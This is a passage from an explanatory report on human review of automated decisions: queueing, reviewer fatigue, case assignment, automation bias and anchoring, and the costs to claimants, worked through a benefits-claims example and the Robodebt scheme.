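A post that looks less borderline on average can be the better one to review. Suppose every post of one type does slight harm. The machine can remove them all, so review adds nothing. Posts of another type are usually valuable but occasionally very harmful. The machine should keep them if the average is clearly good, but review could still prevent a great deal of harm. Two fixed cut-offs on average harmfulness would send the first type to reviewers but not the second.

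Lykouris and Weng compare policies with an ideal system with the same review capacity but no waiting within each stretch of time. If the longest post lifetime increased a hundredfold, their bound on the policy's average excess loss would increase about tenfold, while the excess loss of a system that used only the machine or only people could increase a hundredfold. The policy also did better in simulations than rules that ignored congestion. In both the theory and the simulations, reviewers were always right, so the results don't account for the possibility that busy reviewers make more mistakes.

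### Reviewers whose accuracy falls with load

An extra referral can make the other reviews less accurate as well as delay them. Suppose one more claim a day raised the caseworkers' miss rate from 10% to 11%. The caseworkers would then release four more of the 400 bad claims that the machine refuses each month, at a cost of 4,000. That is 200 for each of the 20 extra referrals, the same as the delay cost at 39 a day.

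*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* models this effect for a batch of cases. It assumes that a person's rates of correct detections and false alarms depend only on how many cases the machine refers. For each possible number of referrals, the method calculates how much referring each case would reduce expected cost, given the person's rates at that workload, and picks the cases with the largest reductions. It then chooses the number of referrals with the largest total reduction. The paper proves that this gives the lowest expected cost.

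Unlike most work in this area, the study tested its policy on people. Participants had two minutes to label objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not, using a decision tree. The first experiment measured accuracy with 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects, using data from 18 of 28 participants. The second compared the optimal policy with a blind one, which referred seven randomly chosen objects from each batch of 30, using data from 14 of 15 new participants. A miss had a cost of 12 and a false alarm had a cost of 8.

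The optimal policy had a lower average cost, and the difference was highly statistically significant, but the researchers don't report its size. In simulations, the optimal policy's cost was at least 15% lower than the blind policy's. A third simulated policy also chose the best cases to refer but always referred the same number, and it did almost as well as the optimal one. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing the right cases rather than from adjusting how many were referred from each batch.

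The decline in accuracy came largely from lack of time. The system labelled unfinished objects at random. A simple model, which assumed that each person finished ten objects and left the rest, matched the measured rates to within ten percentage points. The researchers excluded participants who completed less than 55% of their tasks, which removed some of the people who coped worst with the load. An office that lets caseworkers finish every file might see longer queues instead of less accurate decisions.

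Fatigue builds up over a session, so the order of referrals matters too. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, assume that a person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve as they review more cases. They also assume that cases the machine handles cause no fatigue, and that the person recovers fully between sessions but not during them. Their method, FALCON, bases each referral decision on the case and the number of cases the person has already reviewed. It learns by trial and error to maximise accuracy over the whole session, within upper and lower limits on the person's workload. It may give a moderately hard case to the machine, even when the reviewer is fresh, so that the reviewer is still accurate when a harder case arrives.

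Zhang and colleagues averaged each method's accuracy over different divisions of work between the AI and the person. On four image datasets, FALCON scored 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the best competing method. The gain was larger when simulated experts tired quickly. On one dataset, FALCON scored 71.7% with fast-tiring experts whose fatigue pattern it had not specifically trained on, while the best alternative scored 67.5%.

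All the humans were simulated, and some of them tired. On the same dataset, their accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 100% towards a floor of 40% to 50%. As a check, the researchers used a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again beat the other methods, but the simulated experts in this test were looking at images of colon tissue, not mammograms.

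Records from routine work show a much smaller change over a much shorter period. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, examined more than 170,000 cases that seven readers at an English screening centre read over four years. The rate at which readers recalled women for further tests was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten. A fall in recalls could mean fewer false alarms or more missed cancers, so the recall rate alone doesn't show whether accuracy changed. An office that wanted to use a fatigue curve would have to measure its own reviewers' errors.

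### Sharing cases among several reviewers

When several people can take a case, sending every case to whoever is best at it may overload one of them. Suppose a senior caseworker gets 98% of foreign-income claims and 96% of ordinary claims right, while a junior gets 80% and 94% right. The two kinds of claim are equally common, and each caseworker has time for half of the claims. The senior is better at both kinds, but by 18 percentage points on foreign-income claims and only 2 on ordinary ones. Giving the foreign-income claims to the senior and the rest to the junior gets 96% of decisions right, compared with 92% if the office assigns claims at random.

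In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove that when each person or model has a fixed share of the work, the best rule always gives each one a shadow price and assigns each case to whichever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting that price. In the example, setting the junior's price at zero and the senior's anywhere between two and 18 percentage points produces the right division.

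In practice, the accuracies and prices aren't known in advance. Wu and colleagues' method estimates accuracy from the results of past assignments and lowers the score of any agent that has recently received more than its share of cases. It made fewer errors than random assignment on image, text and tabular datasets. With tumour images split equally between two models, its error rate was about 23%, compared with about 16% for an optimistic benchmark that learned from all the test data and had no capacity limits. Most of the agents were models, although one dataset used recorded answers from human annotators.

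Random assignment is an easy rule to beat, and the method counts all errors equally and does not account for delay. Collecting tasks into batches of moderate size before assigning them reduced errors slightly in the study, but an office would have to weigh that improvement against the wait. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) also assigns cases jointly under limits on each expert's workload. It uses synthetic experts in a fraud-detection setting where errors have different costs.

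### When to hire

Better referral rules can't make up for a team that is too small. Wang and Rachev prove that if the cases an institution must review to meet its safety standard arrive faster than its reviewers can handle them, every policy either violates the standard or lets the queue grow without limit. The institution then has to hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases.

An AI assistant can relieve an overloaded team only if checking its drafts and fixing the errors that reviewers miss takes less time than doing the work by hand. With Bartolucci and Vivo's figures of 0.85 hours per task with the AI and one hour by hand, a team with 10% more work than it can do by hand would need to use the AI on at least 61% of tasks. If it had more than about 18% too much work, using the AI on every task would not be enough.

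Hiring can also pay when the queue is stable. Suppose the benefits office wants to review all 800 claims in the original band, or 40 a day, and pays 20 for each review its staff have time to do, whether or not they do it. With spare capacity for *s* reviews a day, the daily cost of waiting and unused time is

5 × 40/*s* + 20*s*.

This is lowest when *s* is √10, or about 3.2. Waiting and unused time then cost about 1,265 each per month, and the office's total is about 109,100. With the present capacity of 40 a day, the best total is about 114,400, including pay for unused time. The office therefore saves about 5,300 a month, even though its staff are idle about 7% of the time.

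The best amount of spare capacity grows with the square root of the workload. An office with twice as many referrals would need room for about 4.5 extra reviews a day instead of 3.2. Two small offices could therefore keep waiting times short with fewer staff if they combined their queues.

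## Anchoring and shared errors in human review

Hiring more caseworkers shortens the queue but doesn't make them better at spotting the machine's mistakes. So far, the claims example has assumed that the caseworkers' errors are independent of the machine's. In practice, caseworkers may do much worse on the claims the machine got wrong, either because a confusing file misleads both or because seeing the machine's answer influences the caseworker's own. An office needs to know which problem it has, because a better review screen can reduce that influence but can't make a confusing file clearer.

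### Cases that are hard for both

Errors are *correlated* when the machine and the reviewer are wrong on the same cases more often than they would be by chance. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found signs of this in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. Among X-rays with the same correct diagnosis, radiologists who had not seen the AI's predictions gave higher probabilities of disease where the AI did. The radiologists and the AI were reading the same image, so a harmless shadow could mislead both.

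Let *a* be the machine's error rate, *b* the reviewer's error rate and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. The probability that both are wrong is

*ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

The first term is the probability that both judges are wrong if their errors are independent. The second follows from the definition of correlation. If each judge scores 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, the covariance of the two scores is the probability that both are wrong, minus *ab*. The standard deviations are √(*a*(1 − *a*)) and √(*b*(1 − *b*)). The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, and rearranging this gives the formula.

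For valid claims, *a* is 4% and *b* is 2%. A correlation of only 0.1 between the machine's and the reviewer's errors raises the number of valid claims that both wrongly refuse from 7.6 to about 34.

Bad claims need a separate calculation, with *a* at 20% and *b* at 10%. For these claims, a positive correlation helps an office that reviews only refusals, because more of the caseworker's misses fall on claims the machine has already paid and fewer fall on the 400 it caught. The table applies the same correlation to both kinds of claim.

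| Correlation | Wrong refusals upheld, out of 380 | Bad claims released, out of 400 | Total cost | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 | 40 | 158,640 | 93,360 |
| 0.1 | 33.7 | 34 | 163,065 | 88,935 |
| 0.3 | 85.8 | 22 | 171,915 | 80,085 |
| Highest possible | 190 | 0 | 191,600 | 60,400 |

In the last row, the machine gets wrong every claim that the caseworker would get wrong when working alone. The correlation between their errors is then about 0.70 for valid claims and 0.67 for bad ones. It can't go higher, because the two can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is. Even in this extreme case, review keeps about two thirds of the value predicted by assuming independent errors.

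An office that reviews only approvals gets no such help with bad claims. If errors had a correlation of 0.3, caseworkers would find 72 of the 100 bad claims the machine approved, compared with 90 if errors were independent.

### When the machine's answer changes the reviewer's

*Anchoring* occurs when the machine's answer pulls the reviewer's judgement towards it. A closely related term, *automation bias*, means following an automated system despite available evidence that it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of automation bias. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. In a commission error, the person acts on a wrong recommendation. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates omission errors with a radiologist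 who misses a small tumour after signing off a mammogram quickly because the AI marked nothing.

Suppose that caseworkers who see the machine's refusals uphold 80% of the wrong ones and 98% of the right ones. They uphold 304 of the 380 wrongful refusals, at a cost of 121,600. They also release 8 bad claims, which raises total misses to 108, at a cost of 108,000. Adding 15,600 for their work brings the monthly total to 245,200. This is only 6,800 less than using the machine alone, compared with the saving of 93,360 calculated by assuming independent errors.

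Shared difficulty can't explain such a poor result. The anchored caseworkers uphold 304 wrongful refusals, but they would wrongly refuse only 190 claims if they decided all 10,000 without the machine. Anchoring does help in one way, by reducing the number of bad claims they release from 40 to 8. But if they upheld more than about 84% of the wrong refusals, the office would do better to stop reviewing.

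Anchoring also reduces the saving from the referral band. If caseworkers' errors are independent of the machine's, reviewing the band's 800 claims saves about 145,400 a month compared with using the machine alone. If caseworkers see the machine's preferred answer on each claim and follow it at the same rates, the saving falls to about 16,900.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, deliberately gave radiologists some wrong advice and recorded how often they followed it. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

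| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is large even for very experienced readers. But the table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, and right suggestions may have helped, so it can't show how the same readers would have done with no suggestion. A wrong rating also doesn't always lead to a wrong decision about the patient, because neighbouring ratings can lead to the same treatment.

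*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated and a large share of its suggestions were wrong. In the claims example, though, nearly half of the refusals that caseworkers review are wrong, compared with 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the experiment. An office should therefore compare the error rate in such experiments with the error rate among the cases its staff review, which can be far higher than the machine's overall error rate.

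In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI findings and once without. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. With AI, the count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones.

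This design comes close to separating the two causes. In 11 of the 30 readings, the inexperienced readers were already suspicious before they saw the AI's false alarm, which suggests that some of the scans were hard for both the readers and the AI. The false alarm then made them suspicious in 12 more. With only nine readers, the lack of change among the most experienced is weak evidence that experience fully protects readers from the effect of a false alarm.

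In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, the experts had only ten seconds. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, because one type of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells.

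Of 560 assessments made with the AI, 38 switched from right to wrong in line with a wrong AI estimate, and 29 switched from wrong to right in line with a correct one. The AI therefore appears to have done slightly more harm than good at the 25% line. Yet the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. An estimate can move closer to the truth and still cross the line in the wrong direction, so a hospital that judged the tool only by average error could miss a problem with its decisions. Some of the 67 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice.

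On average, the experts moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically end up near 30%, on the other side of the line. A statistical model gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own 0.55. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.50. The time limit didn't make experts switch from right to wrong more often, but the average error in those cases was larger, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. A long queue could therefore strengthen anchoring if it makes reviewers hurry.

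### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer can give the machine too little weight and still become less accurate after seeing its answer. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists read X-rays with or without the AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average.

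This average concealed gains and losses. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how radiologists combine the two opinions:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (own log odds).

The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that the patient does not. The evidence from the AI is the amount by which its prediction should change the log odds. A radiologist who combined the opinions correctly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1, and would count only what the AI added to their own reading. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, and the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as if it were separate from their own.

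Suppose a caseworker thinks a claim has a 25% chance of being bad because a payslip is missing, and the machine also gives 25% for the same reason. The machine's score adds no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 25%, which is below the 29% threshold for refusal, and the office should pay. But only 5% of claims are bad, so a score of 25% looks like strong evidence against this one. A caseworker who gave the score full weight as separate evidence would count the missing payslip twice and raise the probability to about 68%. With the weights from the radiology experiment, double counting would still raise it to about 38%, and the caseworker would refuse the claim.

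Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each X-ray for one lung condition, assuming a human reading costs $10. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. As that cost rises, radiologists should read more of the cases, up to about half, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. This favours dividing cases between the AI and radiologists over having both work on the same case. The result depends on how these radiologists used this AI. The researchers calculate that radiologists who combined the evidence correctly should see its predictions much more often.

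### When reviewers do catch errors

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare results from different tasks. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

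The outcome depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both, outperforming people alone by an average of 0.46. When the AI did, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. People were 81% accurate at classifying bird images alone and 90% accurate with the AI. At detecting fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

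The caseworkers in the claims example are more accurate than the machine, so the anchored reviewer may be too pessimistic an assumption. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

Evidence from real work also gives some reason for optimism. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had seen incorrect scores. The researchers could recalculate the correct scores and compare them with the workers' decisions.

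The workers' decisions changed after the tool arrived, so they did use it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. This held even for reports with a high displayed risk, where they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. A zero produced by a faulty query didn't make the call harder to understand, so there was little reason to expect the workers to make mistakes on the same cases as the tool. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the tool would have calculated with correct data, and even the corrected score may have been a poor guide to the child's risk. The study shows that experienced staff can resist some faulty scores, but it can't show how often they would catch a mistake caused by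 a misleading file.

Information that the machine lacks also helped in the radiology experiment, where clinical history that the AI did not have reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The earlier success may therefore have come partly from people simply answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. The benefit of doing so shrinks as models learn more, so an office may need to measure the value of review again each time it replaces the machine.

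People can also trust a machine too little, a tendency called *algorithm aversion*. If caseworkers still upheld only 2% of wrong refusals but released a third of the bad claims the machine had caught, the cost of those releases would cancel out the benefit of review.

### Telling reviewers that the machine deferred

The referral band assumes that people judge a case the same way whether or not a machine has passed it to them. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested this assumption with real conservation data. The experiments varied whether people knew that the system had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. Telling people that the system had deferred without showing them its prediction significantly improved their accuracy.

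Deferring on only part of a case can have a different effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians saw an AI's predictions for some of a patient's possible conditions but not others. Withholding predictions partly reduced the harm from inaccurate advice, but the clinicians missed more conditions, and so undertreated patients more often, than when they worked without AI. They had all confirmed they understood that a missing prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. They may still have found the lack of a prediction reassuring, or the predictions they could see may have drawn their attention away from the other conditions.

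In the claims example, 287 of the 800 claims in the referral band are bad. If knowing about the deferral raised the caseworkers' miss rate from 10% to 15%, the extra misses would cost the office about 14,350 a month, or a tenth of what the band saves. An office therefore has to measure its reviewers' error rates on cases they know the machine has passed to them.

Some systems label each prediction by how reliable it is. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports a study that sorted the AI's mammogram readings into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases, for which radiologists were meant to rely on their own judgement. Radiologists found 95% of cancers with this guidance, 73.3% with ordinary AI output and 61.7% without AI. The differences in false alarms were not statistically significant.

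Cancer appears to have been very common among the test images, since only 66.4% of the mammograms that radiologists cleared when working alone were free of cancer. In screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, radiologists may respond differently to the same guidance. The researchers call for larger studies in a wider range of screening populations.

### Changing the review screen

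One simple remedy is to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's answer. Conti and colleagues note that readers in a large Swedish trial of breast screening did something similar, examining each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them. This prevents the marks from influencing the first look, but readers can still change a correct answer after seeing them.

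Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. In one part of their experiment, radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then read them again with it. In another, they read each patient's X-ray both ways, at least two weeks apart. In the combined results, seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists less accurate on cases where they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

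An office can avoid this second step by combining the two independent answers with a fixed rule. In the radiology experiment, a formula that used both the AI's prediction and the radiologist's unaided probability scored 0.88 on the ranking measure used earlier for the tumour model ADNEX, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. In the claims example, the office could refuse a claim only when the machine and a caseworker who has not seen its answer both choose refusal. This would remove anchoring but not the errors that arise because a file is confusing. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people might change their reports if they know a formula will use them.

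Hiding the machine's decision is harder when caseworkers review only refusals, because they know the decision as soon as a file arrives. The office could mix in an equal number of approved claims. Reviewing a typical approval loses about 18, so adding 780 would cost about 14,000 a month. If the change made the anchored caseworkers judge independently again, it would recover about 86,600, so even a sixth of that benefit would justify it. The office would also need about twice as many reviewers to keep the queue short. The referral band avoids most of this expense because it already mixes claims the machine would pay with claims it would refuse.

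Hiding the AI's answer from reviewers also removes any help it gives them. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study made smaller errors on average with the AI, and in the chest X-ray study by Sun and colleagues, the best results came from showing the AI's output for selected conditions. An office could test both showing and hiding the answer, then hide it only for the kinds of claim where showing it does harm.

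Another option is to show reviewers reasons for both answers. Recchia and colleagues tried this with 192 people who answered difficult questions with help from a 2023 version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both sides improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. This approach might help more at the benefits office, where so many of the refusals under review are wrong. Asking reviewers to do more research is less promising. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers after searching online, even when those answers were wrong.

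In an interview with the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The evidence for the first two is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence levels nor explanations significantly affected how well people and AI worked together.

Explanations may help only if reviewers can find out when the machine was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and found that only ten gave participants the correct answers as they worked. When people had explanations but no feedback, people and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both,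 they did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero. None of the studies directly compared groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

Planted test cases can both supply this feedback and measure anchoring. The office could take 100 claims it knows to be valid, mark them as refused and mix them with the real ones. This would cost 2,000 in review time. If caseworkers upheld 80 of the refusals, the true rate would probably lie between 72% and 88%. That range would rule out independent errors but would not show whether review was worth keeping, since the break-even point is about 84%. With 400 test claims and the same share upheld, the range would narrow to 76% to 84%.

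The test claims have to be as confusing as the ones the machine gets wrong. If the office picks straightforward claims, caseworkers will spot the errors easily and the test will make review look better than it is. The best source of test claims is the machine's past mistakes. The office could give these files to all the caseworkers but include the machine's answer for only half of them. Errors in the group without the answer would show how hard the files are, and any additional errors in the other group would show how much anchoring adds.

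## Whose losses the model counts

An office can use planted test claims to find out how many wrongful refusals its caseworkers uphold. To decide whether that number is acceptable, it also needs to know how much each one costs. The claims example has used 400, which is the cost to the office. The *decision subject*, the person the decision is about, has different losses.

| | Cost to the office | Cost to the claimant |
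|---|---|---|
| Office pays a bad claim | The payment and any attempt to recover it | None, unless the office later demands the money back |
| Office refuses a valid claim | Appeals, corrections and legal liability | Lost income, debt, illness |
| Claim waits for a decision | Complaints and enquiries | Weeks without income |
| Caseworker reviews the claim | Staff time | Time spent finding documents |

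Most of a claimant's losses from a wrongful refusal never appear in the office's accounts. If the claimant borrows to pay the rent, the office spends nothing extra unless the claimant appeals or sues.

### The claims example at the claimant's price

Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the claimant 4,000. Using that figure instead of 400, and keeping the cost of a miss at 1,000, raises the refusal threshold from 29% to 80% (4,000/5,000). The table shows the monthly totals if the machine's decisions stay the same.

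| Arrangement | Misses | Wrongful refusals | Total at 400 | Total at 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 100 | 380 | 252,000 | 1,620,000 |
| Human alone | 50 | 190 | 326,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Review of refusals, independent caseworkers | 140 | 7.6 | 158,640 | 186,000 |
| Review of refusals, anchored caseworkers | 108 | 304 | 245,200 | 1,339,600 |

If a wrongful refusal is priced at what it costs the office, anchored review costs 80,800 less than having caseworkers decide everything. If it is priced at what it costs the claimant, anchored review costs 329,600 more, because it leaves more wrongful refusals in place. Having caseworkers decide everything becomes cheaper once a wrongful refusal costs more than about 1,110. To choose between these two arrangements, the office therefore only needs to know whether the claimant's loss is above or below that figure.

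Even anchored review becomes more valuable compared with no review. It stays worthwhile until caseworkers uphold about 98% of wrong refusals, up from about 84%.

Paying every claim unchecked would cost 500,000. At the claimant's price, that is cheaper than every arrangement in the table except independent review. But this assumes the office would still receive only 500 bad claims a month, which is unlikely once people learn that it pays every claim.

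Much of the increase comes from keeping a cut-off that suited the old price. In the four groups of scores used earlier, only 200 claims have more than an 80% chance of being bad. If the machine refused only those, it would wrongly refuse 32 valid claims instead of 380, and machine alone would cost 460,000 at the new price. But it would also pay 232 more bad claims. At the office's own price the total would rise from 252,000 to 344,800, so an office that counts only its own losses has no reason to change the cut-off.

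Sending more claims to caseworkers protects claimants at a much lower cost to the office. At the claimant's price, the referral band runs from about 10% to 97%, so it includes the 200 near-certain refusals as well as the original 800 claims. If caseworkers judge independently, reviewing those 200 prevents about 31 wrongful refusals a month and adds about 8,300 to the total cost at the office's price. But the team in the queueing example would need to grow, because 1,000 claims a month is 50 a day and it can handle only 40.

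### Reading the prices behind a threshold

An institution that has never written down a cost table still acts on one whenever it uses a cut-off, as surgeons do with ADNEX. For a cut-off of *t*, the implied ratio is

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − *t*) / *t*.

*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. At the claims example's new threshold of 80%, a wrongful refusal is instead four times as harmful as a miss.

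A cut-off of 50% still involves a judgement about losses, because it gives both kinds of error equal weight. *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, which tests a model for identifying antibiotic-resistant wound infections, uses 50% as a "neutral" reference point but acknowledges this equal weighting and says the cut-off is not a recommendation for treatment.

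The implied ratio describes the effect of a cut-off, which may not be what anyone intended. If an office refers only the riskiest cases because it has few staff, the cut-off reflects its capacity as well as the harm from errors.

*Decision curve analysis* uses the ratio to compare tests for people with different priorities. Its measure is

net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

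where *n* is the number of cases. The last fraction is the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. Analysts calculate net benefit at many thresholds and plot the results as a curve.

For every 10,000 claims, the claims machine catches 400 bad ones and wrongly refuses 380 valid ones. At the office's threshold, each wrongful refusal counts as 0.4 of a miss, so the net benefit is equivalent to stopping 400 − 152 = 248 bad claims with no false alarms. At a threshold of 80%, each wrongful refusal counts as four misses, and the net benefit is 400 − 1,520 = −1,120. Paying everyone has a net benefit of zero at any threshold, so the machine with its present cut-off is worse than paying everyone when the threshold is above about 51%.

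These results match the earlier totals. At 1,000 per miss, a net benefit of 248 is worth 248,000, which is the difference between paying everyone and using the machine alone at the office's price. The standard formula leaves out the cost of review, so the analyst has to subtract it. At the office's threshold, this lowers the net benefit of using the human alone from 374 to 174.

One chart can serve people who disagree about how bad each kind of error is, because each can read it at their own threshold. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that thresholds can differ between patients and between clinicians. But someone has to choose which thresholds to plot. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* compares ways to screen for opioid misuse at thresholds from 5% to 50%, which covers people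 who consider a missed case 1 to 19 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention. A patient who thought a false suspicion of misuse was worse than a missed case would need a threshold above 50%, which is outside that range.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used a largely automated process, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how it worked. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the person didn't adequately explain a discrepancy, the department decided they owed a debt.

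Suppose someone earns 2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the year's earnings gives 1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden 13,000 while on benefits.

The government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. These figures count debts without a legal basis, not false alarms, because some of the people had been overpaid. The settlement has a category for people whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what the government had recovered from them.

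In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017), then Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reported that data matching used to find about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, of which staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. For 2016–17, the department planned about 783,000 interventions. It saved money partly by no longer asking employers for pay records. Recipients had to find the records themselves, sometimes for jobs from several years earlier, so much of the work of review moved from the department to them.

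In about 20% of cases, the department raised no debt after contact with the person. Glenn objected to calling this an error rate and noted that the manual process had a similar figure. The 20% figure doesn't include every error, because it leaves out people who never replied and people whose debts were set too high. Even at the same rate, expanding from 20,000 people to 783,000 would have raised the number affected who owed nothing from 4,000 to about 157,000.

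The Ombudsman also concluded in 2017 that the system complied with legislation. That conclusion deserves little weight, because the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. People could appeal against their debts, and a tribunal rejected income averaging in many decisions, but the government kept using it.

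The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. A Royal Commission later estimated that the scheme had cost A$971.4 million and saved A$406.2 million, a net cost of A$565.2 million. *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* records the prime minister reading out these figures. The estimate covered the government's own costs. The Commission said the wider costs to the economy and society were real but did not try to measure them in that calculation.

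The 2026 settlement set payments for some of those losses. People from whom the government had recovered money can take a fixed payment of A$1,750, and others can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them loss. Those who choose an individual assessment can receive up to A$20,000 for non-economic loss and up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Some victims died by suicide, and the settlement also covers close relatives who developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt materially contributed. The judge said no amount of money could be adequate. The payments were also a negotiated compromise, so they are only a rough guide to what people lost.

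The range of payments shows how far an average price can be from one person's loss. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended recording circumstances likely to affect a person's capacity to deal with compliance checks. The benefits office could use such records to set a separate threshold for the people whom a wrongful refusal would hurt most. If their loss were 20,000, their threshold would be about 95%.

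The settlement will cost the government up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million for an earlier settlement. The court approved it almost eleven years after the scheme began, so a forecast covering only the first few years would have missed most of the liability. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so most of it appears to be money the government had no legal right to demand.

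### Michigan's unemployment system

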